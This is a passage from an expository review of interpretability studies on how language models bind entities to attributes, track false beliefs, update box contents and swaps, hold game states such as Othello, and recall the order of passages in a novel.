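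The same study found that the model stores both colours in the same form and that a separate component at the question selects between them. When the researchers copied this component from a text about a different object in a different colour, the answer changed from the cup's true colour to the colour Anna believed it was, and never to the colour in the other text. A probe could tell the belief from the truth with perfect accuracy using the colour words alone, but the part of the vector that controlled the answer did not distinguish them. A study that relied on the probe would have placed the separation between belief and reality at the wrong token.

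All these mechanisms may fail when stories become less regular. When Prakash and colleagues added a third character, container and drink, all three models still did well if no character could see another, but none reliably solved the version in which some could. Sahin and colleagues cite a 2025 test by Melanie Sclar and colleagues, who searched for difficult combinations of characters entering, leaving, talking and moving things. On those stories, GPT-4o got 9 percent right and Llama-3.1-70B, which is closely related to the model with the lookbacks, got none right. Current models are much stronger, but nobody has tested whether the heads that Sahin and colleagues found control the answers in stories of this kind.

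### Facts come before beliefs in training

Recognizing that someone is wrong about where an object is requires knowing where it is. Rivière, Jones and Trott (2026), in *Developmental Trajectories of Situation Modeling and Mentalizing in Transformer Language Models*, tested whether models learn to track an object's location before they learn to track a character's belief about it. They used saved versions of models from different stages of training and passages of about 80 words. In one passage, David puts wine in the garage and goes out, and Marta moves the wine to the fridge. Each passage ends with an incomplete sentence, such as "David thinks the wine is in the", and the researchers compared the probabilities the model gave to the two places.

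Olmo2 13b, the best of the models, learned to report where the object was at the start and end, and who had moved it. Its accuracy on these basic facts generally improved earlier than its accuracy on false beliefs and reached a higher level. Only the two largest Olmo2 models did better than chance on false beliefs, and only late in training. Pythia models of similar size, trained on about a tenth as much text, stayed at chance throughout.

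This order makes sense, but the final model tracked the situation inconsistently. After "Marta thinks the wine is in the", it favoured the garage, even though Marta herself had moved the wine to the fridge. This error was larger when David held a false belief, as if the model had attributed his belief to Marta too. The word "thinks" also made the model favour the old location in stories where David had seen the move. The model could name the person who had moved the object, but it consistently gave the wrong name when asked who had put it in its first location.

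If binding were clean, a question about Marta would retrieve only what Marta did and saw. Rivière and colleagues measured only behaviour, so their results don't show which step fails. The instruction-tuned version of Olmo2 13b also did badly on CausalToM, which may be relevant. It got 52 percent correct without visibility and 36 percent with it. In a model like this, some of the success on false-belief stories may come from a tendency to name the old location after "thinks".

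### Position, name and direct pointer

Ordering IDs work well when a story has two characters. Gur-Arieh and colleagues asked what happens when a list has up to twenty groups. They compared three mechanisms that could answer a question such as "What does Ann love?":

- The positional mechanism works out that Ann is in the second group and fetches the food from the second group. This is the mechanism that ordering IDs provide.
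- The lexical mechanism looks for the group that contains the name "Ann" and fetches the food in it.
- The reflexive mechanism uses a pointer that comes from the answer itself and leads back to it.

The question "Who loves pie?" shows why a model might need the reflexive mechanism. The answer, "Ann", comes before "pie" in the story, so the vector at "Ann" contains nothing about pie for a lexical search to match. But the vector at "pie" can store a pointer to "Ann". To answer the question, the model retrieves that pointer and follows it back to "Ann".

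In an ordinary text, all three mechanisms lead to the same answer, so a correct answer doesn't show which one the model used. Gur-Arieh and colleagues therefore built pairs of texts in which a single patch sends each mechanism to a different place. In one pair, the original text has four people:

> Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie, Tim loves tea.

The question is what Tim loves, and the answer is tea. In the twin text, Joe loves ale, Ann loves pie, Pete loves jam and Tim loves tea. There, the question is what Ann loves, and the answer is pie. The researchers copied the last token's vector from the twin run into the original run, just before the layer where the model retrieves the answer.

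| What the copied vector carries | Answer in the original text |
|---|---|
| "The second group" (positional) | jam |
| "The group with Ann" (lexical) | ale |
| A pointer to "pie" (reflexive) | pie |
| Nothing that matters | tea |

The patch might have produced "pie" by carrying over the finished answer instead of a pointer. To rule this out, the researchers changed the twin so that Ann loved cod, which doesn't appear in the original text. After the same patch, the model did not answer "cod". It did when they patched one layer later, after the model had retrieved the word. The earlier vector must therefore have contained a pointer, which had nothing to point to in the original text.

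In lists of twenty groups, the positional mechanism dominated at the beginning and end but accounted for only about 20 percent of the answers in the middle. Many of the other answers came from groups close to the right position, which suggests that the model represented the position only roughly. The lexical and reflexive mechanisms made up for much of this imprecision. The pattern held in nine models with between 2 and 72 billion parameters, and Gur-Arieh and colleagues compare it to people's tendency to remember the first and last items of a list best. It also explains why Prakash and colleagues could account for their results with ordering IDs alone, because every item in a list of two is either first or last.

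### A formula for the mixture

Gur-Arieh and colleagues combined the three mechanisms in a formula that gives each group i in the list a score:

score(i) = a · N(i; P, σ) + b · [i = L] + c · [i = R]

P, L and R are the groups to which the positional, lexical and reflexive mechanisms lead. Each square bracket equals 1 if the statement inside it is true and 0 if it is not, so the lexical and reflexive mechanisms each raise the score of a single group. N is a bell curve centred on P, so the positional mechanism also raises the scores of nearby groups. Its width σ depends on where P is in the list:

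σ = α(P/n)² + β(P/n) + γ

where n is the number of groups. The researchers fitted the constants to the model's behaviour, with separate values of b and c for each place in the list. A final step turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one.

In the example with four people, P is 2, L is 1 and R is 3. With invented weights of a = 10, b = 2 and c = 1, a narrow bell curve (σ = 0.5) gives jam a probability of 99 percent, so position decides the answer. Doubling the width of the curve (σ = 1) changes the probabilities to 49 percent for ale, 32 for jam, 18 for pie and 1 for tea. The weights are the same, but the wider curve makes the positional signal so imprecise that the name "Ann" counts for more.

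To test the formula, Gur-Arieh and colleagues used Gemma-2-2B and lists of twenty people who each perform a kind of music on an instrument. They fitted it to part of the results of their patches and compared its predictions with the rest, on a scale where 1 means identical probabilities:

| Version of the formula | Similarity to the model |
|---|---|
| All three mechanisms | 0.95 |
| All three, but with an exact position in place of the bell curve | 0.85 |
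| Equal probability for every group | 0.50 |
| Exact position only | 0.44 |

Position alone did worse than assuming that every answer was equally likely, because it put all the probability on one group, which was often the wrong one. Without the reflexive mechanism, similarity fell from 0.95 to 0.69 for questions about the first item in a group, such as the person, while leaving out the lexical mechanism lowered it from 0.94 to 0.75 for questions about the last item. Position alone did somewhat better in Qwen2.5-7B, with a similarity of about 0.55 on the same task.

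The formula describes a model under an artificial conflict, in which the mechanisms point to different groups. When the researchers made the positional mechanism agree with whichever of the other two mattered more for the question, the model consistently gave the answer they both pointed to. A blurred position therefore need not cause a mistake in ordinary text, though it makes the model depend more on the other two mechanisms. *Shifting Mechanisms* (2026) later used the same kind of patch to study how this balance depends on the way a model encodes token positions. It measures the balance by dividing the number of positional answers by the number of lexical and reflexive ones.

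### Ten thousand tokens of filler

A list of twenty short clauses is very different from a story, where pages may separate one fact about a character from the next. Gur-Arieh and colleagues made their texts slightly more like a story by inserting filler between the groups. They wrote 1,000 filler sentences that contain nothing the model would need to track, such as remarks that something is a known fact. They put up to 500 tokens of filler between groups, making the longest texts about 10,000 tokens long. The model was again Gemma-2-2B, and the task was to say which box an object was in.

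The balance between the mechanisms changed little when the text became ten times as long. With more filler, the lexical mechanism weakened and the model relied slightly more on position. But the positional signal also became less precise, especially for entities early in the text. At 10,000 tokens, the model had almost no usable positional information for the first half of the list, except for the first group. The signal was stronger in the second half.

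The researchers suggest that this could explain the "lost in the middle" effect. The model can still distinguish the first and last groups by position, but for those in between it has to rely on a lexical mechanism that is also getting weaker. This is plausible, but the experiment did not show that these changes cause models' mistakes on real documents. Gemma-2-2B is also a small model from 2024, and much larger models now show only a slight effect when they search through unrelated documents in English.

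In a separate experiment, Gur-Arieh and colleagues tested whether length was the main difficulty. They took lists of 3 to 19 groups and added filler until they were as long as the list of 20. The results stayed close to those for the same lists without filler instead of matching those for the list of 20, so the number of entities that the model had to keep apart mattered more than the number of tokens. This fits the trouble that models had with a mathematics problem surrounded by similar ones. For a novel, it suggests that a large cast is harder to handle than long descriptions.

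### From a list to a cast of characters

Even the longest of these texts is less than a tenth as long as a novel of 130,000 tokens, and it is still a list in which every object appears once and has one box. A character in a novel has many properties at once. *Cell-Based Representation of Relational Binding in Language Models* (2026) reports a scheme that could accommodate some of this. The researchers found that, in texts of several sentences, models use one index for the entity and another for the relation, like the rows and columns of a table. To retrieve the place where a brush was designed, for example, the model combines the index for the brush with the index for "designed in" and gets "France" from that cell. Linear probes can read both indices from the activations. The scheme could keep Anna's letter apart from Anna's house, but it doesn't show what happens when a cell needs a new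 value, as when Ben moves the letter. Tang and colleagues found that models do not update a stored state in such cases.

The ordering IDs are harder to extend to long stories. "Second character" is a clear label when each person appears once in a list. In a novel, characters appear in hundreds of places, and the order in which they first appeared is little help in finding the passage that contains the answer. A model could attach the label from a character's first appearance to every later mention, or it could assign new labels in each scene. The experiments with lists and three-sentence stories can't distinguish between these possibilities.

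The lexical mechanism depends on recognising the same entity in the question and in the text. This is easy when Ann is always called "Ann". The short stories in these experiments sometimes use "she" or "he", but a reader can tell at once who is meant. In *War and Peace*, the same man is called Pierre, Bezukhov, Pyotr Kirillovich, the count and, thousands of times, "he". "Count Bezukhov" refers to Pierre's father at the beginning of the book and to Pierre after his father's death. A search for "Count Bezukhov" would bring back facts about both men and miss the many passages where Pierre is called something else.

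## When the story changes, does the model update a stored state or work it out when asked?

The lookback experiments use facts that never change, such as Carla's cup containing coffee throughout the story. In the letter story, Ben moves the letter after Anna has put it in the desk, so a model must either update a stored state at the move or work out later which of the two sentences gives the letter's current location. In models trained on ordinary text, the evidence so far favours retrieval on demand, though nearly all of it comes from texts of about a hundred words or less. Models trained only on board games or puzzles, by contrast, hold a complete, current state.

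### Seven boxes

Kim and Schuster (2023), in *Entity Tracking in Language Models*, designed the task behind most of this research. A text describes seven boxes with up to three objects in each, followed by up to twelve operations. An operation puts a new object into a box, removes one, or moves one to another box. Here is a shortened example:

> The key is in Box 0, the lamp is in Box 1, the ring is in Box 2. Put the map into Box 1. Remove the ring from Box 2. Move the key from Box 0 to Box 1. Box 1 contains the

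The model has to complete the last sentence with the lamp, the map and the key, in any order.

Kim and Schuster designed the task after finding a flaw in earlier evidence. In 2021, Belinda Li and two colleagues had trained probes on texts about seven beakers of coloured liquid and recovered about three quarters of the beakers' states. But 63 percent of those states had not changed from the start, and an instruction such as "Drain the fourth beaker" reveals the final state by itself. Only 12 percent of the cases required combining the starting state with later changes, and the probe got 3 percent of those right.

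The box task has no operation that empties a box, and a lamp is as likely to be in one box as in another, so a model can't answer from a single word or from general knowledge. It can still do well on untouched boxes by repeating the initial list, which is mostly what GPT-3 did. The best version of GPT-3.5 gave the exact contents of a box in more than a quarter of cases even after seven changes to that box. Kim and Schuster suggest that GPT-3.5 did better because it was trained on computer code, which is hard to predict without keeping track of a program's variables.

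### The contents of one box

Tang and colleagues used this task to study the internal representations of CodeLlama-13B, and repeated the main probing experiments on Llama-3.1-70B. The example in their paper is about 70 words long. They trained linear probes on the vector at the last token before the answer, which is "the" in "Box 1 contains the".

One set of probes predicted the location of each of 100 possible objects, with the seven boxes and "not in any box" as the options. For objects that the text had mentioned, their accuracy was below 30 percent at every layer, compared with about 12 percent for guessing. Another set predicted only whether an object was in the box that the question was about. Their accuracy reached almost 90 percent, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Probes could also identify which objects the text had mentioned.

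Just before it answers, the model has the contents of one box and something like a list of all the objects, but not a full record of which object is in which box. Retrieval on demand predicts this. Tang and colleagues also probed other tokens, including the full stop after the last operation, and got their best results at "the".

The researchers also checked whether the model keeps its inventory in pieces, storing a box's new contents at the sentence that changed them, but they could not decode the updated contents there. They found no evidence that the model goes through the changes one by one after reading the question, either. If it did, the earlier contents of Box 1 should be decodable in lower layers than the final contents, but both were most decodable at about the same layers. This suggests that the model gathers the relevant operations in parallel.

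These failures don't rule out an inventory, because a linear probe can miss information that a model stores in a more complicated form. But simple probes at the same token worked well for the box in question, and that contrast is hard to dismiss.

Adding an object to a box doesn't require the model to update a stored state. Tang and colleagues found that the model retrieves an object from a "put" sentence in much the same way as one from the initial description. It uses partly different attention heads, but they pass on the object's place in the order through nearly the same directions in the residual stream. The model can therefore look up the map in Box 1 like any other binding.

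### A tag that removes too much

Removing an object is harder, because the word "ring" stays in the key-value cache and an attention head could still retrieve it. To see how the model avoids retrieving the removed object, Tang and colleagues compared its preference for each object with and without a "remove" sentence. The sentence made the model slightly more likely to name most objects, apparently because it repeated one of them. The removed object gained the least, so it became less likely relative to the others. Surprisingly, its relative likelihood also fell when the question was about a different box.

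Probes found a signal that an object had been removed at both the object's name and the box number. Erasing the signal at the box number made no difference, but erasing it at the object's name, in an early layer, made the model list the removed object again. The model therefore seems to tag the object as "don't mention this" without recording where it was removed from. This works in the original task because no object appears in two boxes at once.

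Tang and colleagues worked out three situations in which such a tag would cause mistakes and wrote 300 short texts for each. They then tried to fix the mistakes by erasing the tag in a single layer.

| Situation | Failures, 13B model | Failures, 70B model | Failures repaired, 13B | Failures repaired, 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The text removes a hat from a box that doesn't contain it, and the question is about the box that does | 84% | 49% | 66% | 59% |
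| Two boxes each contain a pill, the text removes one, and the question is about the other | 56% | 27% | 73% | 74% |
| The text removes a peach and then puts it in another box, which the question is about | 62% | 1% | 24% | 50% |

In each case, the model fails by leaving out an object that is in the box. The predicted mistakes occurred, and erasing the tag often corrected them, which is much stronger evidence than the probes alone. This repair worked least well for the peach, where the model also has to account for the "put" coming after the "remove". The larger model hardly ever made this mistake, so its repair rate of 50 percent is based on only a handful of texts.

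The pills example is the most worrying one for fiction. If Anna writes two letters and burns one, a model with such a tag may deny that the other exists. Ordinary box tests would not have revealed these mistakes. The 70-billion-parameter model made fewer of them, and newer models may make fewer still.

### Swapping a rabbit for a sock

A swap changes two facts at once without naming either object. Oh and Demberg (2026), in *A retrieval conditioned rebinding circuit for dynamic entity tracking*, studied swaps using texts of about 30 words. Box R contains a rabbit, Box S a sock and Box T a toy. The text then says to swap the items in Boxes R and S, and asks what is in Box R.

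The researchers start from the idea that each box shares a binding ID with its object: 0 for R and the rabbit, 1 for S and the sock, 2 for T and the toy. A model that updates its state at the swap would now link R to the sock and S to the rabbit. Alternatively, it could leave these links alone and change only the ID that it looks for when the question comes. For a swap of the boxes with IDs i and j, the rule is

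ρ(k) = j if k = i; i if k = j; k otherwise

where k is the ID of the box in the question. Here i is 0 and j is 1. The question is about Box R, so k is 0 and ρ(k) is 1. The model looks for the object with ID 1 and finds the sock, still stored where the text first mentioned it. For Box T, ρ(2) is 2, and the answer is the toy.

Patching in Gemma-2-9B supports this account. Information about the object went straight from its first mention to the answer, while information about the boxes passed through the swap sentence. Oh and Demberg found that patching the full stop after the swap had some effect, but only for the box that the twin text asked about. Patching the colon just before the answer had a stronger effect for all three boxes. The model has evidently registered the swap before the question, but mostly applies it afterwards.

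In a test similar to the beer and tea experiment, the researchers wrote a twin text in which the correct answer, an egg, came first in the list. They then copied only the attention patterns of one group of heads into the original run, so that these heads attended to the same positions as in the twin. The model became much more likely to answer "rabbit", the first object in the original text, but barely more likely to answer "egg", which shows that the heads select a position in the text rather than a particular object.

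Oh and Demberg reproduced most of this behaviour with 38 of the model's 672 attention heads. With only those heads, the model was right 89 percent of the time, compared with 100 percent for the full model. With 38 randomly chosen heads, it was right 34 percent of the time, about the rate expected from guessing among three objects. Circuits in Gemma-3-12B and two Llama models also recovered most of the full models' accuracy. In the Llama models, however, the IDs appeared mainly in the keys, so changing the query had little effect.

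These results cover cases where only one swap affects the answer, although the experiments also included more boxes and an irrelevant extra swap. Two relevant swaps would be much harder. Suppose the text swaps R with S and then S with T, and asks about Box T. The model has to start with the last swap, which leads from T to S, and then apply the first, which leads from S to R, the box that originally held the rabbit. Applying the swaps in the wrong order gives the sock. A model that retrieves on demand doesn't have to update boxes that nobody asks about, but it still has to combine the changes in the right order.

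### Models that hold the whole board

The best evidence that a transformer can hold a complete and current state comes from the board game Othello. Players take turns placing discs on a 64-square board, and each move flips the opposing discs it encloses. *Emergent World Representations* (Li, Hopkins and colleagues, 2022) trained a small transformer only on lists of moves. After 20 million games of random legal moves, the model almost never predicted an illegal one. Probes classified each square as empty, black or white from the model's vector at the latest move, with an error rate as low as 1.7 percent. When the researchers edited the vector so that the probe gave a different colour for one disc, the model's predicted moves changed to match the new board.

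Those probes needed a hidden layer to work. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found that a linear probe is even more accurate, at 99.6 percent, if it distinguishes "mine" from "yours" instead of black from white. They could flip a disc on the model's internal board by adding a single direction to its activations. *Chess-World-Model* (2026), a benchmark that treats chess as a test in which every detail of the state can be checked, lists similar findings for models trained on records of chess games.

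So the whole board is available at every move, even if nobody asks about a particular square. But the model doesn't produce it by updating the previous board. Nanda and colleagues point out that updating move by move would take one layer per move, and the model has eight layers while a game can last 60 moves. The model therefore has to work out much of the board in parallel from the list of moves.

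The running-state hypothesis therefore claims both that a summary of the current state exists at the latest token and that the model made it by changing an earlier summary. The first claim could be true without the second, and the Othello model is evidence only for the first.

Even OthelloGPT seems to use simpler rules as well as its representation of the board to predict moves. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) gives the usual account, in which the model works out the board and then uses it to find legal moves. But Nanda and colleagues found that from about the middle of the game, the right moves often appear in an earlier layer than the complete board. They suggest that simpler rules may be enough when few squares are empty. The model still seems to use the board at this stage, because editing its representation changed the predicted moves.

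### Combining changes in pairs

A model can also work out a final state from a list of changes by combining the changes with each other. In *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, Li, Guo and Andreas (2025) trained language models on sequences of 100 rearrangements of three or five objects. The models had to give the order of the objects after every rearrangement. Most of the experiments used Pythia-160M, which is very small by current standards.

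If the model worked through the sequence one step at a time, it would need a new layer for each rearrangement. But the grouping of rearrangements makes no difference as long as their order stays the same:

a₁a₂a₃a₄ = (a₁a₂)(a₃a₄)

The first layer can combine neighbouring pairs of rearrangements, the next can combine those pairs into groups of four, and after ℓ layers a token can hold the combined effect of the last 2^ℓ rearrangements. Seven layers are enough for 100 rearrangements, since 2⁷ is 128.

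The models' activations matched this scheme. The share of states that probes could decode grew roughly exponentially with depth. Patching showed that the stretch of early tokens the model no longer needed also grew roughly exponentially. Some models also used a shortcut, first computing whether the total number of swaps was odd or even, which rules out half of the possible orders, and then finding the right order among the rest. Which method a model learned sometimes depended only on the order of its training examples. Li, Guo and Andreas found no evidence that any of the models simulated the swaps step by step. The models were accurate on sequences up to about the length of those in training, but their accuracy fell steeply on longer ones.

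These models accumulate the combined effect of a growing sequence of changes. This is close to what Oh and Demberg's remapping rule would become if a text contained many swaps, but models trained on rearrangements compute the result at every step because their training requires it. The researchers leave open whether models do anything similar with situations described in ordinary language.

### A hidden variable in ordinary-looking text

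Jerpelea (2026), in *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text*, tried to use text closer to ordinary prose than games and rearrangements are. Jerpelea had Gemma-2-2B write 400,000 ordinary-looking passages of 256 tokens each while steering it in one of eight directions taken from a sparse autoencoder. The eight directions were treated as a ring, and at every token there was a 5 percent chance that the steering would switch to one of the two neighbouring directions. A reader would not notice the steering, but the choice of words contained faint clues to the current direction.

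An ideal observer can keep a running estimate of it. Let b(i) be the probability of direction i before the next token x, T(i, j) the chance of switching from i to j, and P(x | j) the probability of that token under direction j, given the text so far. The new estimate is

b′(j) ∝ P(x | j) · Σᵢ b(i) T(i, j)

This is a running state in the full sense, since each estimate comes from the previous one. Jerpelea trained a 110-million-parameter model on the passages, then used a linear probe to try to read the ideal observer's estimates from the model's activations. The probe explained about half of the variation in those estimates (R² = 0.49). It was right about the direction 57.7 percent of the time, compared with 76.2 percent for the ideal observer and 12.5 percent for guessing.

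Jerpelea concludes that the model tracks the hidden variable, and it must do so in some form. But another model, trained on text in which the direction could jump anywhere, did nearly as well on the same passages, with an R² of 0.41. The two models' performance was indistinguishable before the first switch in a passage. Most of the success therefore seems to come from recognising clues in the recent text, and only a small part from learning how the variable moves. The study also did not intervene on the model's estimate. The variable leaves traces in almost every word, so it is more like the mood of a passage than the location of a letter, which may go unmentioned for a hundred pages.

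### Is the memory in the model or in the decoder?

Good decoding results may not show that a model keeps a running state, because the decoder itself may be storing the information about earlier events. *Structured Decoding of World States from Language Model Representations*, by Binwen Liu, includes a control that shows this problem. The paper uses simulated stories from an older set called bAbI, in which people walk between rooms, pick things up and put them down. The shorter type averages about 22 sentences and the longer about 74, so these stories are longer than most in this field.

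Liu took the vector at the end of each sentence from a middle layer of Qwen2.5-7B and trained decoders to say where every person was and who held each object. A fixed rule then supplied the location of the object:

- If someone is holding the object, it is wherever that person is.
- If nobody is holding it, it is where it was after the previous sentence.

So when Mary picks up the milk and walks to the garden, the milk goes with her, and it stays there when she puts it down and leaves. The decoders differed in how they connected one sentence with the next:

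| What the decoder uses to find people and holders | Accuracy for object locations |
|---|---|
| Each sentence's vector on its own | 46.2% |
| The vectors, plus a learned tendency for things to stay as they are | 67.4% |
| The vectors, plus learned transitions that depend on the current sentence | 98.1% |
| The same transitions, but with the sentence's input embeddings in place of the model's vectors | 98.5% |

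The decoder did just as well on input embeddings (last row), so its score of 98.1 percent does not show that the language model follows the story almost perfectly. Input embeddings are the vectors with which tokens enter the model, before any attention, so they contain nothing about earlier sentences. The decoder only needs to read from them that Mary has walked to the garden, and it carries this information forward itself until she walks somewhere else. Using only past sentences barely lowered the score, to 97.3 percent, so looking ahead does not explain it.

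The 46.2 percent is better evidence about the model, because this decoder estimates people's locations and holders from one vector at a time. It got people's locations right only 51 percent of the time and holders 75 percent. This fits Tang and colleagues' finding that a sentence's last token doesn't hold a full inventory. But even this decoder gets some help from the rule for objects that nobody is holding, and a vector from one layer and one token can't show what the model stores elsewhere. A fairer measure of the model's own memory would be how much this decoder's accuracy drops when input embeddings replace the model's vectors. Other studies that claim to decode the state of a story should include the same comparison.

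### How many changes can a fixed number of layers handle?

Theorists have studied the limits of what transformers can do. *The Illusion of State in State-Space Models* (2024) describes state tracking as working out the state of the world after a sequence of updates. The simplest example is tracking a light switch, which requires knowing only whether someone has flipped it an odd or even number of times. Tracking the order of five objects as someone rearranges them is among the hardest state-tracking problems with a finite number of states.

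The difficulty is that an attention head in layer 10 can read only what lower layers have written at earlier tokens. If each new state depends on the one before, it has to appear at least one layer higher. Mozer, Siddiqui and Liu (2026) describe in *The Topological Trouble With Transformers* how the state moves up through the model until no layers are left. A model with 80 layers could make at most about 80 such updates.

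Combining updates in pairs gets around this limit for long sequences, but not for sequences of every length. According to *Olmo Hybrid* (2026), no transformer with a fixed number of layers can solve the hardest tracking problems at every length, assuming a standard conjecture about parallel computation holds. Stories are finite, though, and in *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way*, Merrill and Sabharwal (2025) calculated how long a sequence of updates a transformer could handle if its weights were ideal. With 32 layers, it could handle 107 updates, and with 80 layers about 440,000. Every four additional layers double the length. So an 80-layer model could in principle follow a change at every token of a 130,000-token novel.

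That applies to the best possible weights, which training may not produce. Merrill and Sabharwal did find that small transformers trained on hard tracking problems needed about as many layers as the theory predicts. But a language model has to use the same layers for grammar, vocabulary and everything else, and nothing in its training requires it to reserve them for tracking boxes or letters.

Many changes in a story don't need such long calculations. "Ben moved the letter to his coat" establishes where the letter is, whatever happened to it before, so a model only needs to find the latest sentence of this kind. But the result of a swap depends on what was there already, as does the result of "Move the contents of Box 1 to Box 2", which Kim and Schuster included in a harder version of their task. When they trained a smaller model on that version, nearly all its mistakes involved instructions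 that depended on the current state of a box. *Chain and Causal Attention for Efficient Entity Tracking* (2024) uses only such moves in its most difficult test. Mozer and colleagues report that its theorem requires log₂ n + 1 layers for n changes of state, or five layers for 12 changes and eleven for 1,000.

Researchers disagree about how much the hardest cases matter. *Transformers Provably Learn Chain-of-Thought Reasoning with Length Generalization* (2025) lists following entities in a narrative among the abilities that depend on state tracking. *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* (2026) argues that problems of intermediate difficulty may be more typical of what language models have to do. Fiction seems likely to fall in this intermediate range, since characters rarely swap five things a hundred times but do carry bags that contain other things.

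Depth can also cause errors after very few steps. Mozer and colleagues discuss an experiment on Gemma-2-9B with sentences like these: Fred takes a day off, gets out his fishing pole and drives to the bank. At "bank", the deeper layers interpret the word as a riverbank. The lower layers at later tokens don't have access to that interpretation, so when someone asks whether Fred will find a cash machine there, the model may begin its answer as if the bank were a financial one. Newer models make this mistake much less often, but their lower layers still can't use what deeper layers worked out at earlier tokens.

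### Writing the state down

Written reasoning gets around this restriction. If a model writes "The letter is now in Ben's coat", those words enter the bottom layer as new tokens, so every layer can use a state that was previously available only at the top. Each note can record the result of a few changes, so the model can build on it instead of repeating the whole calculation.

Merrill and Sabharwal prove that for the hardest problems, the number of reasoning steps has to grow faster than the logarithm of the text's length, so a few extra words at the end are not enough. In practice, written steps may also help for a simpler reason. Tang and colleagues found that the part of the "removed" signal that identifies the box weakens as more operations follow. They suggest that written steps break the task into short stretches, over which the signal is still strong.

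A written note helps only if the model goes back to it. Mozer and colleagues describe a game in which Gemini 3 had to think of a number and answer a player's guesses with "higher" or "lower". It picked 42 in its written reasoning, but replied "lower" when the player guessed 42. They also argue that a model should not need to write anything down to decide what an ambiguous word like "bank" means, since people don't. They prefer recurrent models, which pass information from deep layers back to earlier ones as they process a text.

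When a model writes out its reasoning, a correct answer doesn't necessarily show that it tracked the story in its activations. A model that notes every move of the letter keeps a running state in its written text, and probes of its activations before it starts writing may find no trace of that state.

### Task, training or names?

The studies that found a complete state differ in several ways from those that didn't:

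| Experiment | What the model has to produce | Training | Does the text name what changes? | Whole state at the latest token? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boxes | the contents of one box, at the end | general text and code | yes | no |
| One swap | the contents of one box, at the end | general text and code | no, only the boxes | no |
| Othello | a legal move, at every step | this game only | the square played, but not the discs it flips | yes |
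| Rearrangements | the order of all objects, at every step | extra training on this task | no | yes, in the upper layers |

Tang and colleagues' main explanation is names. In their texts, the key and the lamp appear as words that the model can retrieve at any time, so it has little need for a separate record. In a list of Othello moves, no token shows that a disc has changed colour, so the model has to work this out. But names can't be the whole explanation, because Oh and Demberg's swap sentence doesn't name the rabbit or the sock, and the models still left both where they were. A single swap may be too easy to require anything else.

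Differences in training separate the studies more clearly. Whether an Othello move is legal depends on discs all over the board, so every prediction during training rewards a model for having the whole board ready. Li, Guo and Andreas trained their models to give the full order of the objects after every rearrangement. In ordinary text, the next word hardly ever depends on the contents of seven boxes, and Tang and colleagues cite research suggesting that models don't learn to compute what their task doesn't directly require.

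The box task could be used to distinguish between these explanations. Researchers could train one copy of a model to list all seven boxes after every operation and another to report a single box at the end. They could train each on texts that name the moved objects and on texts that say only "the contents". If the complete inventory appears whenever the model has to list all the boxes, the training explains it. If it appears only when the names are missing, Tang and colleagues' explanation is right.

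Stories mix both kinds of change. "Ben moved the letter to his coat" names the letter, and a model can find that sentence later. If Ben then leaves the coat on a train, the letter's location changes too, but the story doesn't mention the letter again. When someone asks where the letter is, the model has to use the coat's location to answer.

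## How does a model know when in a story something happened?

In the letter story, Anna puts the letter away in the first sentence, and we learn only in the last sentence that Ben had written it a week earlier. To say which of two events came first, a person must either remember when each one came up or work out the order from the events themselves. Psychologists have proposed both explanations for how people do this, and an experiment with a whole novel has now tested them on language models.

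### Drifting context or a chain of causes

The first explanation relies on what psychologists call temporal context, a background state of mind that changes slowly and leaves its mark on every memory. Howard and Kahana (2001), in *A Distributed Representation of Temporal Context*, describe it as a vector t that changes a little with each new item:

t(i) = ρ · t(i−1) + input(i)

The number ρ lies between 0 and 1 and sets how much of the old context survives each step. In earlier models the input was random noise. The similarity of two contexts then depends only on how far apart they are:

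t(i) · t(j) = ρ^|i−j|

With ρ = 0.9, the contexts of neighbouring items have a similarity of 0.9. The similarity falls to 0.35 for items ten steps apart and to less than 0.01 for items fifty steps apart.

Random drift explains why people remember recent items best, but not why remembering one item makes its neighbours easier to remember. Howard and Kahana therefore proposed that retrieved context, rather than random noise, drives the drift. When a person remembers an item, the context in which they met it comes back and mixes with the present one. This mixture helps them remember other things that happened around the same time.

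The similarity of two contexts shows how far apart two events were, but not which came first. A person could work out the order by comparing both contexts with the present one, because the more similar context should belong to the more recent event. If the two events were close together in time, the similarities would be nearly equal and the order hard to judge.

The second explanation is that a reader can work out the order of events from cause and effect, without a record of time. For example, Ben must have written the letter before Anna could put it in the desk. In their review *The causal structure and computational value of narratives* (2024), Chen and Bornstein conclude that a story's causal structure strongly affects episodic memory, the memory for particular events a person has experienced.

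Shuffling a text separates the two explanations because it breaks the chain of causes but leaves every passage with a position. A reader should do much worse on the shuffled text if they rely on the plot, but not if they rely on a record of time.

### Which passage came first?

*Assessing Episodic Memory in LLMs with Sequence Order Recall Tasks* (Pink, Vo and colleagues, 2024) presents a test in which a person or a model sees two short passages from a book and has to say which appeared first. The dataset has about 36,000 pairs of passages from nine books. Without access to the books, eleven models got between 49 and 57 percent of the pairs of 50-word passages right, so a general sense of how stories go is not enough to do the task.

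To find people who had read a whole novel, the researchers invited Goodreads members who had recently finished Agatha Christie's detective novel *The Murder of Roger Ackroyd*. The 155 readers answered from memory, on average seven and a half days after finishing the book. With 50-word passages, they were right 64 percent of the time. Their accuracy rose to 76 percent when the passages were more than 25,000 words apart, but they did not reliably beat guessing when the passages were less than about 4,000 words apart.

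*Temporal Context Reinstatement Drives Episodic-Like Order Memory in Long-Context Language Models* (Pink, Vo and colleagues, 2026) compared 97 of these readers with two models, Llama-3.1-8B and Llama-3.1-70B. Each model received the entire novel, about 93,000 tokens, followed by two passages and the question. The researchers removed dates and chapter numbers from the book. They also presented every pair of passages in both orders, so that a preference for answering "A" could not affect the result.

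On the same 296 pairs, the models showed the same pattern as the readers. Their accuracy was close to chance for passages near each other and at least 70 percent for passages far apart. The smaller model's accuracy did not differ significantly from the readers' at any distance. The larger model did better than the readers at distances of 16,000 to 24,000 words.

The researchers then cut the novel into blocks of four sentences and shuffled the blocks, making four different versions with 600 pairs of passages each. Both models did about as well as on the original, with no significant differences in accuracy, and they still did better when the passages were far apart. This is strong evidence against the causal explanation, at least for this task, because the models should have done better on the original if the plot had been helping them much. They were also unlikely to be relying on a memory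 of the novel from their training, because they had almost certainly never seen the shuffled versions.

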